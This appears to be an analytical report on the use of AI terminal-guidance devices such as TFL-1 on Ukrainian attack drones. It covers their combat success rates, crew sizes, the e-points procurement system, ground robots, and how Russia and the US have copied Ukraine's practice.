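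The pilot has to lock on before the drone enters the jammed area. A similar device from another company, ZIR, can lock on from about a kilometre away, well outside a 300-metre jamming zone. More powerful jammers can cut the link much earlier, before the pilot has seen a target. A device called VGI-9 addresses this with a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area.

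A person still chooses the target, so this would normally count as a semi-autonomous weapon under US policy. But once the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack if the pilot has locked on to the wrong truck. The guidance is also imprecise, so the weapon will probably hit a tank but not necessarily where the armour is thinnest.

### From a few test flights to mass production

Engineering was the slowest step, taking nearly two years, according to Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones*. Pilots of the 58th Brigade began using TFL-1 in March 2025, according to their commander's statement in Startup Reporter's *Ukrainian Defence Tech Startup The Fourth Law Raises Funding*. Within four months the device had completed codification, which gives a product a stock number in NATO's common format, and more than a dozen drone makers had adopted it,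 according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian developer of AI systems for FPV drones attracts funding* (2025). Two months later the manufacturer Vyriy began mass-producing drones with TFL-1 already fitted, according to Hubina's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025).

Codification opens the state's online purchasing platforms, DOT-Chain and Brave1 Market, to a product's maker, as razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone* explains. It doesn't mean that NATO has endorsed the product. Later versions could then become available faster. The Fourth Law and another manufacturer started work on a joint drone in spring 2026, and units could order it by July, DroneXL (2026) reported. An American service might wait more than two years for procurement money after a successful trial.

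UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* reports that all ten test launches hit their targets and that army units immediately asked for 30 more devices. The Nemesis brigade then bought 100 and succeeded in about half of its first 20 combat uses. With so few uses, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%, but the drop from 100% still suggests that the tests were easier than combat.

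Other estimates are higher. People from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies told CSIS that autonomous navigation raised success rates from 10–20% to 70–80%. CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, but the midpoints of the two ranges imply a fivefold one. The Fourth Law claims a two- to fourfold improvement. The unit's result is probably the best guide to early use because it comes from a count of actual attacks, though the public source for that count is a trade website.

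### The crew of a small attack drone

The three to six people who carry out a typical attack do quite different jobs, and terminal guidance affects only some of them.

| Person | Task | With terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Flies the drone and finds the target | Still needed until lock-on |
| Sensor operator | Watches video from other drones and signs of jamming | Still needed |
| Engineer | Prepares the drone and its explosive | Still needed |
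| Commander | Decides whether to attack | Still needed |
| Relay pilot, on some missions | Keeps a second drone in the air to pass on the radio signal | Sometimes unnecessary |
| Driver, for mobile crews | Moves the crew and hides the vehicle | Still needed |

The guidance device mainly reduces the number of launches needed for each hit. A crew needs nearly seven on average at a 15% success rate without the device, and two at a 50% rate with it. If four people spend 20 minutes on each launch, their combined time per hit falls from about nine hours to less than three, although each aircraft still needs four people. If the device adds 10% to the price of a drone, the cost of drones per hit falls by about two thirds.

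Long-range drones need much more preparation, so counting only the operators would leave out most of the work. An operator of the Lyutyi, which attacks targets deep inside Russia, told CSIS that he receives a 15- to 20-page plan for each mission from analysts he has never met. The drone can fly parts of the route by itself, but the final approach is mainly manual.

### The Unmanned Systems Forces

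In 2024 Ukraine made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch of the armed forces. They have their own brigades, including Nemesis, but most army brigades also have drone units.

The branch publishes unusually detailed results. According to h.ua's *СБС за три місяці виконали 710 тисяч бойових місій* (2026), its units flew 710,564 missions from September to November 2026, about 435,700 of them strikes, and 82 members of the force were killed. The units claimed to have hit 188,145 targets, or one for every 2.3 strike missions. That is close to Nemesis's early success rate with TFL-1, but the comparison is rough because one bomber can hit several targets on a mission.

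The commander, Robert Brovdi, says staff checked the figures in Delta, the software that Ukrainian forces use to share maps, video and reports. Delta is the military's own system, so the check was not independent. The force also says its average cost per Russian soldier hit fell from $1,212 in September to $859 in November. Better methods may explain the fall, but so might larger Russian attacks that gave the crews more targets.

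Weather still makes a large difference. *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* (Vivdych, 2026) reported that the force's daily count of soldiers hit fell 36%, from 688 on 12 November to 437 on 13 November, when Russian troops attacked under fog.

### Earning equipment with points

Ukrainian units earn "e-points" for successful missions they log in Delta, and can spend them on equipment at Brave1 Market. A unit that likes TFL-1 can order more without persuading a headquarters to write a requirement. The makers learn what units choose with limited points, which is better evidence of demand than praise after a demonstration.

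The points also affect what units do and record. Crews may prefer targets that earn more points over less visible work that helps the infantry more. A unit in a quiet sector has fewer chances to earn points, and one that lacks good drones may fall further behind because it can't earn enough to buy better ones. The state therefore still has to supply units by need as well as by results.

### What is in regular use in late 2026

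Companies often call a drone "autonomous" when it only follows a programmed route or finishes an attack that a pilot started. Tech Policy Press' *Military AI* attributes some of this confusion to the lack of a clear legal distinction between "autonomous" and "unmanned". The table lists the main functions separately.

| Function | Extent of use | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | Tens of thousands of drones with TFL devices a month | Trade report by DroneXL, July 2026 |
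| Finding and attacking targets with no operator | No complete system in the field | CSIS analysis, mid-2026 |
| Swarms that coordinate by themselves | Small experiments | CSIS interviews, early 2025 |
| Ground robots | 31,398 missions in October 2026 | Defence Ministry, from points data |

Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, so those with TFL devices are probably still a minority. But they have spread quickly since 2024, when Ukraine built nearly two million drones and ordered its first 10,000 AI-enhanced ones.

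The evidence on full autonomy is less consistent than the table suggests. CSIS says that nobody has fielded full autonomy from start to finish and that Russia's V2U drone has come closest, but later in the same analysis it says that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". RBC-Ukraine cites Ukrainian experts who describe the V2U's navigation as only partly autonomous, so the drone's exact abilities are unclear. The evidence on swarms is older, but CSIS still described one pilot per drone in 2026, which suggests that swarms had not become routine.

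Ground robots have spread because people can no longer safely do some of the work. Speaking at an event recorded in CSIS's *Adapting Under Fire*, Honcharuk said drones had pushed medical evacuation back from two kilometres to as much as 15. Robots now carry supplies and wounded soldiers through this zone. Farrell (2026) reports in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* that their missions more than quadrupled between January and October 2026, and that almost every brigade has a company or battalion of them. Units earn points for missions, so some of the increase may come from better record-keeping.

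Most of these missions are simple supply runs, and they do not show that one person can supervise several robots. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but people controlled the machines remotely. In 2026 CSIS still described ground robots as dependent on a continuous link to an operator. The robots take people out of danger but may not reduce the number of people needed to operate them.

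### How lessons spread, and where they stop

Some lessons spread through people who both fight and teach. The National Guard's Typhoon unit has its own engineers to modify drones and also trains operators (C4ISRNET, 2025). Manufacturers provide instructions and work with drone schools, which have added autonomous functions to their courses.

CSIS gives training times for autonomous functions of 30 minutes to a day, which is more plausible than the claim, repeated by UAS Vision, that a new operator can learn TFL-1 in about ten seconds. Even a day may teach an operator little more than how to use the switch. Recognising that the red square has settled on a decoy takes more practice, and Patriot crews suffered because their training left out the computer's mistakes. A recruit's attitude also matters. An instructor told LB.ua (2026) that overconfident recruits take a long time to correct, so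 he would rather train a motivated beginner.

Written guidance has come more slowly. In early 2025 Ukraine had no formal strategy for replacing soldiers with uncrewed systems and no legal definition of an autonomous weapon. The military was still developing guidelines for installing and using guidance devices that frontline units already had.

Learning in combat can also be deadly. Science at Risk's *The FPV war* describes a safety pin that keeps a drone from exploding until its crew has taken cover. The pin was not always standard, and the article calls such changes "written with the blood of our crews". It also describes a team that found pilots could adjust a camera's exposure in flight to see better against the sun, and told other manufacturers.

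Another difficulty is that Ukraine has about 400 types of drone. ZIR needs several weeks to a month to fit its device to each new model, and drones with analogue cameras may need digital ones first. Delta helps by putting information from different systems on one map, but it doesn't make their batteries or mounting brackets compatible.

### What other forces have copied

Russia has borrowed heavily from Ukraine. It is building Svod, its equivalent of Delta, and has organised drone units along the front. FPRI's *Russia’s Drone Line Experiment* (2026) describes how one Russian command divided the area starting ten kilometres beyond the front line into 22 sectors for its specialist units. The command also limited its forces to 4,000 FPV drones a day.

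In the United States, the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), an order that Hegseth signed on 10 July 2025, let colonels and their equivalents buy, test and train with small drones. It covers drones of up to 55 pounds (25 kilograms) and treats them as consumable supplies, because they "resemble munitions more than high-end airplanes". It set several deadlines and limits:

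- Every squad should have cheap, expendable drones by the end of 2026, with units in the Indo-Pacific first.
- Weapons boards have 30 days to answer a request to arm a small drone.
- Software updates should take hours after an automated security check.
- The services had to set up experimental drone units by 1 September 2025.

The order is closer to Ukraine's practice in speed than in incentives. A colonel needs budget money, whereas a Ukrainian unit can earn points by succeeding in combat. Colonels may test autonomous drones only if the drones are unarmed and the conditions are controlled, and a general or admiral must approve large purchases. The order sets no target for the number of people per drone. It also removes small drones from the joint minimum training standards and leaves each service to set its own, which could produce the uneven training seen in Ukraine. *US soldiers must train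 on 'new basics' of unmanned systems, officials say* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Army officials were still explaining the "new basics" soldiers needed to learn.

Some control has since moved back to the centre. In February 2026 the Army secretary promised a soldier-led drone marketplace (Fletcher, 2026, *Rapid scaling, soldier-led market key to US drone ambitions, Army secretary says*). In June the Department of War put all such marketplaces under its new portfolio manager, and any new one now needs that manager's approval. A single catalogue should make it easier for units to compare ratings, but it could slow down a unit that wants something unusual.

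The Army also tried a 600-member Unmanned Assault Battalion in Europe to apply lessons from Ukraine, but closed it after less than a year. *As experimental drone battalion ends, Army aims to push drones* (Sampson, 2026) quotes officials who say the unit was always temporary and that drones belong at every level, down to the squad. The battalion's members have returned to airborne infantry duties. They can take their experience to other units only if the Army keeps track of them and uses them as instructors.

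### Does the practice suit other wars?

Drones caused less than 10% of casualties in the war in Ukraine in 2022 and up to 80% in 2025, according to a French study cited in The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026). This is the first argument for copying Ukraine, because an army that learns to use and resist drones only after a war begins could lose many soldiers in the meantime. Oleksandra Molloy, who interviewed Ukrainian practitioners for the Australian Army's research centre, argues that the lessons apply at every level from the individual soldier to strategic command.

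Sceptics point out that conditions in this war are unusual. Ukraine is short of soldiers, and much of the front moves slowly, so crews can prepare hidden positions a few kilometres away. The Unmanned Systems Forces' strikes in autumn 2026 averaged 3.55 kilometres in depth. The small drones that the US order sends to Indo-Pacific units first could help defend a beach but could not cross the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest point. Sadler also notes, in *Ukraine's battlefield is evolving and new report outlines learnings for the UK*, that conventional firepower is still needed.

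Equipment designed for one war can perform badly in another. The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone to US requirements from the early 2010s, when forces in Iraq and Afghanistan faced little jamming. The drone used fixed radio frequencies and did badly in Ukraine. Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits to the country while developing a replacement. A force that copies Ukraine's drones exactly could likewise find them unsuited to a different war.

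Other armed forces can copy Ukraine most safely where they face the same threat. Livingstone (2026), in *These are Ukraine’s $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy*, reported that in March 2026 the United States and its allies sought Ukraine's interceptor drones, which cost about $1,000 each, after spending billions of dollars on missiles in three days. Ukraine had developed the interceptors against the Iranian-designed Shahed, so there was good reason to expect them to work against similar drones elsewhere. Crew sizes are harder to copy. A force in the Pacific would have longer flights over water and fewer places to hide, so it would need to measure how many people its own drones require.
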